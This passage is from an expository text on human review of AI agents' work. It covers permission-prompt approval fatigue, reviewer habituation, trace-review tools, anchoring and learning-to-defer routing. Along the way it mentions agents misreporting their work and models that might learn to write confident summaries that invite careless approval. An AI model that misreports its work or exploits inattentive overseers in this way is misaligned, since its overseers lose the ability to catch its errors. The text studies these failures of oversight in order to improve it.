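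People could not watch all this work as it happens. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Following every agent one at a time would take researchers about three times their working hours. Interruption at this scale works only if people can tell which run to look at, so it depends on an alert or a question, much as the other mechanisms do.

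### Whether people read what they approve

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August its figure was 97%. A high approval rate does not by itself show approval fatigue, though Anthropic offers both numbers as signs of it. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will still approve 99.9% of commands.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands,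 regardless of session length.

With a reviewer this inattentive, approval before publication is worth far less than it seemed. When the housing editor recognised 80% of the wrong reports, her five minutes of review were justified if a mistake would waste about five hours. If she recognised only 13.6%, a mistake would have to waste about thirty hours.

The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of those. Having people approve everything the classifier let through would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers had refused those 116 at their usual rate, they would have caught about 16, so the testers and the classifier probably tended to miss the same commands. Six cases are too few to measure how strong that tendency is.

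Anthropic had an interest in how these results turned out, because it published them to justify replacing permission prompts with the classifier as Claude Code's default on several plans. Nothing in the test environment belonged to the testers, so they had less reason to be careful than programmers working on their own projects. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session comes from comparing testers who saw one at different points. Still, the testers were professionals, the dangerous commands were meant to be obvious, and six out of seven testers approved the one they saw. Even if programmers caught such commands three times as often on their own projects, they would miss more than half.

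Anthropic also looked at real sessions its safety systems had flagged between May and June. A model judged that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in which the classifier decided. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

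Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some time switched off the permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. Asking people for approvals they find pointless can therefore lead to less oversight than asking for fewer approvals.

Reviewers can also start to approve more often over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from coding agents. These reviews take place after the agent has finished its work but before the change enters the project's code. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Between the first and last tenths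 of their experience, approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points, and comments on particular lines fell by 22%.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would have the same effect, since reviewers have less to say about changes that need no correction. They found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval while the calendar date barely did, which counts against a general improvement in the agents. However, experience and date rise together for each reviewer, so their effects are hard to separate. Over the same months, approval of changes written by people in the same projects fell, which makes general leniency unlikely but does not help to choose between habituation and better agents. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and say they cannot rule out that it improved.

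The median delay between a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that delay was probably time in a queue. It therefore does not show how long reviewers spent reading each change.

### Whether fewer requests would preserve attention

Mitchell and colleagues argued in August 2026 that the problem goes beyond approval fatigue and that "oversight degrades the overseer". An approver must know the task well enough to judge each action, remember the plan and the steps so far, and foresee consequences, usually while trying to do her own work. In their account, prolonged use of automation weakens the attention, awareness and skill this requires. People then take shortcuts, such as assuming that fluent writing is accurate, and approve actions they have not understood.

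Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility that training makes careless approval more common. If developers treat approval as evidence of good work, a tired reviewer's quick approvals teach the next model that whatever she approved was right. The model may then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which encourage more careless approval. This loop could arise even if nobody wants careless reviewers.

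The argument concerns both fatigue and loss of skill, which have different remedies. An editor who has read forty requests may recover after a break, but an economist who no longer extracts figures herself needs practice. The evidence for lasting harm is also weaker. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from self-reports, other kinds of automation, or people writing essays with a chatbot, and they call the finding of reduced brain connectivity in essay writers initial evidence.

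They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, and answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as the plan unfolds. The interruption figures from Claude Code suggest that people do adapt to some extent, since experienced users move from approving each step to intervening. They also consider the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, and reply that using an explanation takes attention and that a wrong explanation can mislead the reviewer.

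A more promising answer, which Mitchell and colleagues partly give themselves, is to ask people less often and about more important things. They propose limits within which an agent may act freely, automatic checks for whatever needs no judgement, and review of related actions in one batch. The figures from Anthropic's testers show how good the selection would have to be. Suppose that a reviewer who sees a few requests refuses 17% of dangerous commands, and one who sees more than fifty refuses 5%. A filter that forwards a dangerous command with probability *f* then improves on asking about everything if

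0.17*f* > 0.05,

which means that *f* must exceed about 0.29. Even a mediocre filter would therefore help. But a perfect one would raise the rate only to 17%, so the reviewer would still approve five dangerous commands out of six.

Reducing the number of requests is not enough if each one still shows only a command. Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of Claude's plans when asked to approve them, compared with 3% of permission requests. The difference may reflect taste as much as scrutiny, since a user can reject a sound plan because she wants something else. But it suggests that people engage with a request when they can see what it means for their goals. A request from the housing agent might show the ten figures that matter beside their source passages, instead of asking for permission to run a publishing command.

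Asking less often also has a drawback that the calculation leaves out. A person consulted once in three hours is fresh, but she has not followed the run and may not know why the action matters. This is Bainbridge's problem again, and she may approve just because she lacks the context. Mitchell and colleagues suggest prompts such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?", which resemble the question that reduced overreliance in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment with plans. Mitchell and colleagues also want people to do the underlying task regularly without AI. Both measures take time, so the office loses some of the time it saved by sending fewer requests.

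An office can test whether its reviewers are still checking the work by planting known errors, much as Anthropic did with its testers. For example, the office might put an annual rent among the monthly ones in a report. If the editor approves it, she may need a break or a different task. Mitchell and colleagues warn that records of such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge her performance. They also recommend that the person who approves the work should not benefit from its approval. A user of a coding agent usually does benefit, because every refusal delays the task she wants finished.

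## Review after the machine finishes

A reviewer who waits until the run is over has the finished result, every step that led to it and, usually, time to look things up. Review at this point can involve three tasks, each of which reveals different errors.

The editor in the housing office can check only the output. She will notice a missing chart, a column that does not add up or an absurdly high rent, but she will miss a wrong rent that looks plausible.

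She can also read the trajectory, which shows whether the agent opened the source it cites and whether it dropped part of the request. But much of a trajectory is the agent's own account of its work, so if the agent mistook an annual rent for a monthly one, its notes will repeat the error.

Or she can compare the output with something independent of the agent, such as the table on the statistical office's website. This exposes the wrong rent even if the report and the notes agree. But it works only for the figures she looks up, and a table of rents doesn't help her decide whether the report should have covered mortgages.

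### Errors that people miss in a long record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, its actions and regular screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three errands at once and could step in whenever they liked. Even so, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe collections, and ten of twelve calculations of a family's savings from annual aquarium passes were wrong. The errors were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed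 only two.

The second study tested three ways to summarise a finished run: a flowchart of the steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the list. They also spent longest with the list, almost nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half. Each format had its own tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's steps looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because the steps can look sensible even when the agent misread something at one of them.

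For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list and linked each requirement to the evidence in the trace. Every participant judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
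| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface did not help people catch any more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants rejecting fewer right answers. They recognised wrong answers about 15% faster, but with so few participants this could be chance. The evidence that misplaced confidence rose is only slightly stronger.

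The design of the interface may explain the confidence. The researchers prepared its annotations by hand from the agent's own account, so a green tick showed only that the agent claimed to have met a requirement, even when the claim was wrong. Participants could also search the web, and many did the task again themselves, which few people would do for an everyday errand. This may have narrowed the gap between the two interfaces.

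### Comparing one piece of evidence with another

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Trace2Flow, a program that turns the record of a finished run into a graph for reviewers. Each node is a step, and each line shows where a step's output went. A reviewer can open a node to see its input and output, and can run the step again. Twenty people who used AI agents at least weekly carried out 46 reviews. In half of the reviews, they had a chat window with the final output and a checklist of completed steps. In the other half, they had the graph as well.

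With the graph, participants recalled 94% of the agent's main steps, compared with 78% without it. They answered 82% of the questions about the process correctly, compared with 57%. They recognised that the task had gone wrong in 15 of 23 reviews (65%) with the graph and 7 of 23 (30%) without it, though how much the graph helped depended on the error.

| What went wrong | Source of the error | Recognised without graph | Recognised with graph |
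| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fictional place in a CV counted as European | Agent | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Relevant and irrelevant articles went to each other's destinations | Prompt | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Non-fiction books never reached their own sheet | Prompt | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Old customer reviews went into the sheet along with new ones | Agent | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The graph helped most when the error changed the graph's shape. For example, the books should have gone to three sheets, and reviewers could see that a branch was missing. The error with the fictional place was a bad judgement inside a step that otherwise looked normal, so the graph added little. Participants with the graph recognised 10 of 11 errors in the prompt and 5 of 12 errors by the agent, though two tasks of each kind are too few to generalise from. They could recognise the prompt errors only because they also had a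 description of the task's purpose. In those cases the agent had done what the prompt asked, so a reviewer with only the prompt would have had no reason to object.

Wu and colleagues also watched recordings of the reviews. People who looked only at the output succeeded in 1 of 10 reviews. Those who looked at both the output and the graph, but did not compare them, succeeded in 4 of 8. Those who compared sources, for example by checking the output against the prompt or rerunning a step, succeeded in 17 of 23. People who compared sources without the graph still succeeded in 6 of 10. In the other five reviews, people looked only at the graph or showed no clear pattern, and all five failed. One participant had seen three CVs and three rows in the results and assumed that all was well. The participant compared this to reading a bank statement, where "you assume the summary is correct without checking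 each entry".

Participants chose their own way of reviewing, so the cross-checkers may have been more careful to begin with, or may already have suspected a problem. The study also included only runs with errors, so someone who rejected everything would have had a perfect score, and nobody knows how many good runs the graph would lead people to reject.

False alarms can take up a lot of reviewers' time, as an example from mathematics shows. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) checked formulas that AI agents had translated from a reference work into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. Lean guarantees that a proof is valid, but the agent may have proved a slightly different formula from the one in the book. One of their checks calculates both sides of the formula at sample points to see whether they agree. They combined it with two checks by AI models and a test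 for statements that are true only because they are empty.

The combination let through 5 of 289 wrong translations, while a single reading by GPT-5.5 let through 28. It also flagged 82 of 182 correct translations, compared with 32 for the single reading. It therefore caught 23 more errors but raised 50 more false alarms. The improvement cannot be attributed to the numerical check alone, because the combined method also read each formula more often. The numerical check will also pass a formula that fails only at a few isolated points, unless the program happens to sample one of them.

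### What a post-editor's effort measures

Translators have reviewed machine output for longer than anyone else, and the field has three standard measures of the effort. *Time* is usually words per minute or seconds per word, as in ALPAC's experiment. *Keystrokes* are the characters that a post-editor types or deletes, which the editing software records. *Edit distance* is the smallest number of changes that turns the machine's text into the corrected one. For post-editing, it usually takes the form of a rate,

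(insertions + deletions + replacements + moves) / words in the corrected text,

in which moving a whole phrase counts as one change.

If a machine writes "The average tenant pays 9,600 euros per month" and the post-editor changes "month" to "year", she has replaced one word in eight, a rate of 12.5%. She has pressed nine keys, five to delete and four to type. This might take her two seconds if the figure struck her as absurd, or two minutes if she had to find the passage in the original. Edit distance and keystrokes therefore measure only the work of correcting, while time also includes the work of checking, which Kay thought was the larger part.

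All three can mislead someone judging the quality of the review. If the post-editor overlooks "month", her edit rate for the sentence is zero, the same as for a perfect translation. If the edit rate falls after a translation agency adopts a new language model, the model may be better, or editors may be checking its fluent sentences less carefully. The rate can also rise because an editor prefers her own phrasing to an equally good one. To tell these explanations apart, the agency has to count the remaining errors, for instance by having a second translator compare a sample with the original.

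A post-editor who reads both languages can always check the translation against the original text beside it. Most people who review an agent's work don't have an independent source already open, and the housing editor has to look for hers.

### Whether to answer before seeing the machine's answer

A post-editor who reads the original first already has some idea of the translation before she sees the machine's version. The order may matter because of *anchoring*, in which an answer someone has already seen pulls their own judgement towards it. Several experiments in medicine have examined whether people should see an AI tool's answer before or after forming their own.

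In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI tool's conclusions together with the image. The other eight recorded their own diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the tool's conclusions. When the tool reported a finding, 71% of the diagnoses in the first group agreed with it, compared with 65% in the second. The second group rarely revised their diagnoses. They changed 70 of 10,560, or about 5% of those on which they and the tool disagreed. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so recording a diagnosis first took no extra time.

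Overall accuracy was similar, at 91% for people who saw the tool's answer immediately and 90% for those who gave their own answer first. The tool alone reached 94%. The order made little difference overall because it had opposite effects on good and bad advice. Fogliato and colleagues show these opposite effects for findings on which radiologists normally agree, where the right answer is most certain.

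| | Accuracy when the tool was right | Accuracy when the tool was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saw the tool's answer at once | 96% | 62% |
| Answered first | 94% | 66% |

Let *q* be the probability that the tool is right. Seeing its answer at once then gives better results when

0.96*q* + 0.62(1 − *q*) > 0.94*q* + 0.66(1 − *q*),

which means when *q* is above two thirds. By this calculation, people should answer first if the machine is often wrong and look at its answer first if it is usually right. The threshold is rough, because some of the four percentages are uncertain by several points. It also treats all errors as equally bad, and an office may care much more about the rare case in which the machine is wrong.

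*From Tool to Teammate*, a preprint by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), reports a later trial that also found little difference. The trial gave 70 doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who consulted the AI first scored 85%. Those who assessed the case first scored 75% before seeing the AI's answer and 82% afterwards. The true difference between the two groups' final scores could plausibly range from 2 points in favour of answering first to 8 points against it. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who consulted the AI first scored 9 points higher, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. However, *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, a review of research on lung scans, cites two studies in which readers found about 2 percentage points more of the nodules when they used the AI after their own reading,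 though they took longer.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first pasted their assessment into the AI system along with the case. The system's instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but the researchers saw signs in the transcripts that it had not. Asking the person first keeps the system's answer from influencing hers, but the two answers are independent only if the system also works without seeing hers.

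Anchoring also depends on how experienced and how rushed the reviewer is. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an AI tool marked harmless structures in brain scans as possible aneurysms. Inexperienced readers called the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the tool and in 7 of 30 with it, while very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave their own estimate a weight of 0.57 and the AI's 0.41 when they had time, but 0.50 and 0.48 under time pressure. Neither result comes from varying whether reviewers answer before or after seeing the AI's output, but both suggest that a hurried novice would benefit most from writing down an answer first.

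Reviewers of agents usually start with the agent's closing summary, which may be the worst place to start. *First Impressions* (2026) tested AI-written summaries of product reviews and found that they swayed people's ratings more when read before the reviews than after. The reviews had the same influence in either order. The housing editor could act on this with little extra work by opening the sources for the main figures before she reads what the agent says about them.

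In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose that a person and an AI system judge each case separately, without the person seeing the machine's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Using recorded judgements from ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos, Berger and colleagues calculated that this procedure would be more accurate than AI advice in every dataset, by 4.5 percentage points on average.

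The gain comes from how people handle disagreement. In about 21% of cases, the AI was right and the person was wrong. People who received the AI's answer as advice adopted it in only 34% of these cases, whereas an independent second person sided with it in 71%. In another 13% of cases, the AI was wrong and the person was right. People who received the advice kept their own answer in 80% of these cases, whereas the second person rejected the AI's answer in only 47%. The procedure thus gains about 8 percentage points in the first situation (0.21 × 0.37) and loses about 4 in the second (0.13 × 0.33). With an AI system that is right less often, it could lose more than it gains.

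The procedure needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and it cannot correct an error that the first person and the AI both make. It is also less practical for long tasks. A radiologist can judge an image twice in a few minutes, but to answer independently of the housing agent, an economist would have to write the report herself. She could still extract the ten most important figures before seeing the agent's, then compare the two lists.

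### More changes than people can read

Independent judgements take time, and in software companies the work that needs review has been growing faster than the number of reviewers. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI tools to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

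| | Earlier level | Level by April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Because the company also had more active developers, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved twice as many changes without comment. The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. If that rise and the 3.1-fold growth are measured from about the same date, roughly nine times as many changes were entering the code without human review.

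Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, so the figures do not prove that they became careless. He and colleagues also compared changes that the company labelled as AI-written with other changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-written changes received 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. Reviewers apparently did not review AI-written code less carefully than other code. Review became thinner across all changes as their volume rose.

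This was one company with unlimited AI budgets and a public target, and evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Across the 224 organisations in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and typically 8 percentage points fewer of those with one. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, presumably because a few prolific people caused it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project reviewed almost everything it merged, and in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four out of five agents received more comments than those from people.

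### What a flat revert rate shows

The company's merge rate, the share of pull requests that enter the code, fell gradually from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, also fell slightly. These figures are not enough to conclude that the lost human reviews had little value.

The merge rate cannot support that conclusion because it records the reviewers' own decisions. A reviewer who approved everything unread would have a merge rate of 100%. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the review, but a missed defect leads to a revert only if somebody notices the fault, traces it to a particular change and chooses to undo that change instead of repairing it.

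Let *e* be the share of changes that arrive with a serious defect, *d* the share of those defects that review catches, and *u* the probability that someone later undoes a change whose defect got through. The share of changes that people revert for this reason is then

*e*(1 − *d*)*u*.

With *e* at 10%, *d* at 50% and *u* at 20%, 1% of changes are reverted. If review then catches only 25% of defects, the share of changes that carry a defect into the code rises from 5% to 7.5%. The revert rate rises to 1.5% if *u* is still 20%, but it stays at 1% if *u* drops to about 13%.

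Such a drop is quite possible, because developers have less reason to undo a change when an agent can write a repair in minutes, and a defect in code that nobody has read may take longer to find. At the company, AI use was associated with a 2.6-fold rise in bug-fix pull requests per developer, compared with a 1.8-fold rise in all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired new AI-written code or old faults. But in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature.

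The flat revert rate is evidence against a collapse in review. If review had gone from catching half of the serious defects to catching none, and nothing else had changed, reverts would have doubled. The rate may also have stayed flat because automated reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or because the code arrived with fewer defects. But slow problems, such as security holes or code that becomes hard to maintain, may not lead to a revert for years, if ever.

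Review is also one of the ways programmers learn what their colleagues' code does, a benefit that defect counts don't measure. If agents write the code and automated reviewers approve it, the company may have nobody who understands a part of its product when that part fails. To find out what its reviewers miss, the company could have an experienced programmer review a random sample of merged changes again, but that would take time from the people who already have twice as much to review.

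## Choosing which cases a person sees

A company whose reviewers can't keep up has to let some work through unread. If it can estimate which cases are likely to be wrong, it can assign its reviewers to those.

### When a review is worth its cost

The test that decided which of an agent's actions deserve approval also works for each case in a pile. If nobody reviews a case, the expected loss is *pL*, the chance of an error times the loss that a repair would avoid. If a reviewer who catches and repairs a share *d* of errors looks at it, at a cost of *c*, the total is *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + *c*. Review is therefore worthwhile when

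*pdL* > *c*.

Suppose a translation agency has a machine translate a manual of 1,000 segments (usually sentences), and 100 of the translations are wrong. If the agency knows only this overall rate, *p* is 0.1 for every segment. If all errors do equal harm, the inequality then holds for every segment or for none, so the agency should review everything or nothing.

Suppose that software flags 90 of the 100 wrong segments, along with 180 of the 900 correct ones. A person reviews these 270 segments and never sees the other ten errors. If each review takes one minute and the reviewer repairs 80% of the errors she sees, the rule gives different results for the flagged and unflagged segments.

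| Group | Segments | Wrong | Chance of error | Review pays if an error costs more than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All segments, no flag | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 12.5 minutes |
| Flagged | 270 | 90 | 33% | 3.75 minutes |
| Not flagged | 730 | 10 | 1.4% | 91 minutes |

If each remaining error wastes half an hour, the agency should review only the flagged segments. It then spends 270 minutes on review instead of 1,000, and 28 errors remain instead of 20. A flag can also justify more review. If each remaining error wastes only ten minutes, the agency should still review the 270 flagged segments, whereas without the flag it should review nothing.

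The next table varies the quality of the flag and of the reviewer.

| What the person reviews | Segments reviewed | Errors never seen | Errors left if she repairs 50% | 80% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Flag: 90% of wrong, 20% of correct | 270 | 10 | 55 | 28 | 19 |
| Flag: 90% of wrong, 50% of correct | 540 | 10 | 55 | 28 | 19 |
| Flag: 50% of wrong, 10% of correct | 140 | 50 | 75 | 60 | 55 |
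| 270 segments chosen at random | 270 | 73 | 87 | 78 | 76 |

The number of repaired errors is the total number of errors multiplied by the share the flag catches and by the share of those the reviewer repairs. Improving the reviewer therefore helps more when the flag catches more errors. Raising the repair rate from 50% to 90% removes 36 more errors when the flag catches 90% of them, but only 20 more when it catches half. False alarms add no errors in this calculation, but they double the work in the third row and may cause approval fatigue, which would lower the repair rate.

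The table also leaves out errors that reviewers introduce into correct segments. Suppose the reviewer who repairs 80% of errors also wrongly changes 2% of the correct segments she sees. Reviewing everything then leaves 38 errors, 18 of them new, while reviewing only the 270 flagged segments leaves about 32. Extra review can therefore add work and make the result worse.

### Predicting which translations are wrong

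In translation, the flag comes from *quality estimation*, the tool that Kay lacked. It works from the original and the machine's version, without a human translation for comparison. Some systems score each segment, and the agency chooses a threshold for flagging. A stricter threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. Other systems mark the words that seem wrong.

Researchers compare these systems each year at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes Google Translate's entries for 2025. Recent work aims to give more detail about a translation than a single score. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) trains models for "error-aware" estimation, and *Unlocking Fine-Grained Translation Quality Estimation in LRMs* (2026) uses models that reason before they answer. In terms of the rule, a score changes only which segments a person reads,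 while a correctly marked word also lowers *c*, because she knows where to look.

"Linguistic diversity is challenging and references still help" gives the main findings of the 2025 comparison in its title. A reference is a human translation of the same text. An agency deciding which segments to review has no references, since it would hardly need machine translation if it did, so it has to find errors without them, which is harder. Because languages differ in difficulty, a flag that catches 90% of errors in German may catch a far smaller share in another language. The agency should measure that share separately for each language it sells.

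### Learning when to defer

A flag estimates whether the machine is wrong, but the decision to pass a case to a person also depends on whether the person would do better. *Learning to defer* is an area of research on training systems to take both into account. It grew out of work, going back to Chow in 1970, on programs that can decline to answer when they are unsure.

Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the machine is wrong on case *x*, *h*(*x*) the probability that the expert is wrong, and *β* the cost of asking her, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error. If the machine keeps the case, the expected loss is *m*(*x*). If it defers, the expected loss is *h*(*x*) + *β*. It should therefore defer when

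*m*(*x*) − *h*(*x*) > *β*.

Suppose that *β* is 0.1. On a legal term, the machine is wrong 40% of the time and the translator 5%, so the machine should defer to her. On a pun, the machine is wrong 60% of the time and the translator 55%. Deferring would lower the chance of error by only 0.05, which is less than *β*, so the machine should handle the pun itself. A rule based only on the machine's confidence would send her the pun first, because the machine is less confident about it.

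Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to learn such a policy from examples of the expert's past decisions. The system has a classifier, which answers, and a rejector, which decides whether to defer. The usual training methods, which improve a model by many small adjustments, don't work on the true loss because it jumps between values as a decision changes. Mozannar and Sontag replaced the true loss with a smooth *surrogate* loss that generalises cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers.

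The surrogate treats "ask the expert" as one more possible answer. Each training example teaches the model to predict the correct label and also to defer, with more weight on deferring when the expert's answer is easier to get and more reliable. The surrogate is *consistent*, which means roughly that a flexible enough model with enough data will arrive at the best deferral rule by minimising it. Because real models and their data are limited, later work has looked for guarantees that hold for a restricted class of models. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) is one example, and it also covers several experts.

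An office that buys its translation model usually can't retrain it. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) distinguishes a single-stage approach, which trains the predictor and the deferral rule together, from a two-stage approach, which keeps an existing predictor and trains only the deferral rule. The second suits this office better, but the office still needs a record of how its own reviewers did on past cases.

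A record of each expert's accuracy soon goes out of date. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) point out that clinicians work in shifts and may become less accurate when tired, while standard methods assume that the same experts are always available. Their method decides one case at a time, chooses among the experts present, and learns only whether the chosen action was right. It sometimes picks an action at random, because it can't detect that an expert has improved without sending her cases.

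Dang and colleagues measure the method by its *regret*, the difference between its total loss and that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. They prove that expected regret over *T* cases grows no faster than *T*^(2/3), under assumptions that include simple linear scoring. The bound on average regret per case therefore shrinks as *T*^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many cases, or four times as many under a more favourable condition.

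The proof also assumes that the system always gets feedback on whether its choice was right. When nobody reviews a segment, the translation agency doesn't find out whether that choice was right unless a customer complains.

### Letting confidence decide who judges

Some systems choose cases for human review by the AI's confidence alone, without modelling the expert. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI rater searched the web and judged 50 times whether each sentence was factually accurate. Its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with the most common verdict. When confidence was 62% or lower, the majority verdict of several online participants replaced the AI rater's.

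The AI rater alone was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the human majority, so asking people to judge every sentence would have lowered accuracy. But on the 280 sentences with low confidence, people were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI rater. Combining the two gave the right answer on 89.3% of all sentences.

These percentages imply that the AI rater made about 236 errors, only 111 of them among the 280 sentences that people judged. The rater was confident in the other 125, so no person saw them. Low confidence flagged 47% of the errors and 10% of the correct verdicts, much like the weakest flag in the table of translated segments. Even if people had judged all 280 sentences correctly, overall accuracy would have been only 93.5%.

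Measuring an AI rater's confidence by how often its repeated attempts agree naturally produces some confident errors. The attempts disagree when the evidence is unclear, but they all agree if the rater misreads a source the same way each time. A rater that mistook an annual rent for a monthly one in all 50 attempts would report complete confidence.

The people in the study also received a harder mix of cases. Their majority verdict was right on 80.6% of all sentences but only 71.3% of those the rule sent them. An agency that measures its reviewers on ordinary work will therefore tend to overestimate *d*. If the translation reviewer repairs 60% of the flagged errors instead of 80%, 46 errors remain in the manual instead of 28.

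People gave about 30 more correct verdicts on the 280 sentences than the AI rater did, but each sentence needed five or six ratings. At the participants' average pace, each additional correct verdict took about two hours of work.

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI rater could still help people on the sentences it was unsure about. They showed different groups different parts of its output. Overall accuracy improved only when people saw the search results and selected quotations without the reasoning or verdict.

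| What participants saw | Accuracy when the AI rater was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing from the AI rater | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Everything, including verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly lower than with no help |

With the quotations, the combined system reached 91.3%. Some of the gain over 89.3% may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, the combined system reached 90.3% when practised participants worked without help, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing these participants the AI rater's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate. An office that tests an aid on new staff should test it again once they have gained experience.

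The researchers also chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on the same sentences they used to report the result, which probably makes the 89.3% figure look slightly better than it should. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *READY or Not*, a study from the data company Scale AI. They look for the cheapest review policy that reaches a required reliability, then test it unchanged on cases they didn't use to choose it.

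In their example, an agent reads a patient's record, answers a question such as whether a kidney injury followed a scan, and gives its confidence. The policy decides which answers a clinician must review. Across 750 cases, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time without help and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. A buyer could not have seen this difference of nearly ten reviews per hundred cases from the accuracy scores alone. Presumably Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

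Chatrath and colleagues can compare policies of this kind by replaying saved runs, because a review after the agent has finished doesn't change what it did. If a person steps in halfway, the rest of the run may go differently, so the office has to run or simulate the task again under each policy.

### One reader or two

The largest test of this kind of selection was in Swedish breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to a procedure in which an AI system helped decide how many people read each mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and its immediate results.

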